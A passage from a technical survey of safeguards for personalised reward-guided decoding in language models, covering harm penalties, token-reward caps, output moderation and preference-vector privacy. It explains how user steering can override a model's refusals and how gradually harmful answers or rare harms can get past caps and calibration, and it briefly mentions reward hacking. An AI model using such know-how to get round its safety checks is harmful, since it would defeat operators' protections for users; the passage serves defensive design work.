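A harmlessness reward learns to penalize whatever its labellers objected to, which may include swearing or frank medical language as well as dangerous instructions. Trache gives the example of a patient who needs explicit words to describe symptoms. If users couldn't adjust such a reward, it would impose the labellers' manners on people who don't share them. It would be better to train a narrow reward for serious harm, which the operator controls, and a separate one for tone, which users can set as they like.

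### A harm penalty outside the user's control

The most direct safeguard subtracts a cost from the user's reward. For a candidate token *v*, the score becomes

$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(v\mid s)+\lambda\,\big[r_w(s,v)-\kappa\,c(s,v)\big]$$

where $r_w$ is the personalised token reward, *c* is the harm predicted by a separate cost model, and κ is a price that the operator sets. The cost model should see neither *w* nor the user's stated preference. *CAPTURE* supports this separation: because safety training is so easy to undo, the constraint should sit outside anything a user can revise.

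The hard part is choosing κ. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate it from a limit on average harm, which they call the budget:

1. Have the base model write several answers to each of a small set of prompts.
2. Score every answer for reward and for cost.
3. For a trial value of κ, weight each answer by $e^{(r-\kappa c)/\beta}$ and compute the average cost that steering would produce.
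4. Raise κ if the average is over the budget, lower it if there is room to spare, and repeat.

The search works because raising κ never raises the average cost. In the earlier example with a 95% chance of refusal, suppose the two openings are complete answers, complying has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and refusing has 0 for both. With β = 1 and no penalty, steering raises the chance of complying from 5% to 51%. Setting κ to 3 lowers the chance back to 5%, and setting it to 4.65 lowers the chance to 1%.

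κ depends on the reward, which differs between users in a personalised system. If another user's vector gives complying a reward of 6, the same κ of 4.65 lets the model comply 17% of the time. The operator therefore has to either calibrate κ for each user or limit the rewards and calibrate for the worst case.

Rare harms are also easy to miss. If the base model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time, ten sampled answers will all be refusals in 60% of cases, leaving no harmful answer to use for calibration. Because the budget applies to the average over all prompts, many safe answers can offset a few very harmful ones.

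Chittepu and colleagues report a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness with both best-of-N and token-level steering. Best-of-N performed better of the two and came close to methods that fine-tune the model. It also fits the theory better, because the budget is a limit on complete answers. The researchers describe token-level steering as a heuristic without an exact guarantee.

### A cap on the token reward

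A cap limits how much any user vector can affect the choice of a single token. Suppose λ times the token reward is clipped to between −1.25 and 1.25. The reward can then change the gap between two candidates' scores by at most 2.5, so greedy decoding keeps any refusal token that is at least 12.2 times as likely as its strongest rival. "Sorry" is 19 times as likely, so decoding keeps it. The expert user in the earlier example would still get "statistically", because that word needed a lead of only 1.20.

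The clipping needs both an upper and a lower limit, because PAD's rewards are log-ratios that can be far below zero, and a large penalty on "Sorry" has the same effect as a large bonus on "Sure".

A per-token cap limits a whole answer less than it limits a single token, because small pushes add up. Ten tokens with a relative gain of 2.5 each come to 25, enough to outweigh almost any preference of the base model. An answer that gradually becomes harmful through a series of plausible words can therefore get past the cap, and so can a request that the base model had only a 60% chance of refusing.

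No published study seems to have tested a cap as a safety measure. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that capping token rewards reduced reward hacking, but they measured the general quality of answers.

### A check on the finished answer

A moderation model can also check the complete answer before the user sees it. It doesn't have to predict how a partial answer will end, and the user's vector doesn't affect its output. This is probably the first safeguard to add to token-level steering.

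The check can't make up for careless steering, though. If steering raises the share of harmful answers from 5% to 51% and the check misses one in ten of them, about 5% of all answers are harmful and still reach the user, the same share as the base model produces with no steering and no check. The user also has to wait for the whole answer instead of reading it as the program writes it.

Besides blocking an answer, the moderation score can guide a search for a less harmful one. The method in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) runs this search for every prompt by adjusting the numbers that represent the prompt inside a frozen model, and it doesn't force a refusal. The search needs only forward passes, but each attempt requires generating and scoring another response, which adds to the computation needed for steering.

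### Privacy of the preference vector

Anyone who has a user's stored preference vector and the reward model can score two answers on, say, immigration to predict which one the user would probably favour, even if the user never raised the subject. The accuracy of these predictions depends on the features, and nobody appears to have measured it for a PAD-type vector.

Gârbacea warns that harmless-looking preferences about style and content can reveal political views, health conditions, finances and sexual orientation. Kirk and colleagues think profiling is a greater risk when a system infers traits from behaviour than when users state them. By that reasoning, a vector fitted to someone's clicks needs more protection than one they set themselves.

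Gârbacea wants users to be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, and prefers readable representations to opaque embeddings. People can read named weights for humour or detail, but not the fitted vectors of methods like PReF, whose entries have no fixed meaning.

A user's vector *w* is simple to delete, since no other user's rewards depend on it. But if the user's comparisons also helped to train the shared features, deleting *w* doesn't remove their influence on those features. An operator can reduce the exposure of a user's preferences by fitting *w* on the user's device, sending it only with each request, and keeping no copy afterwards.
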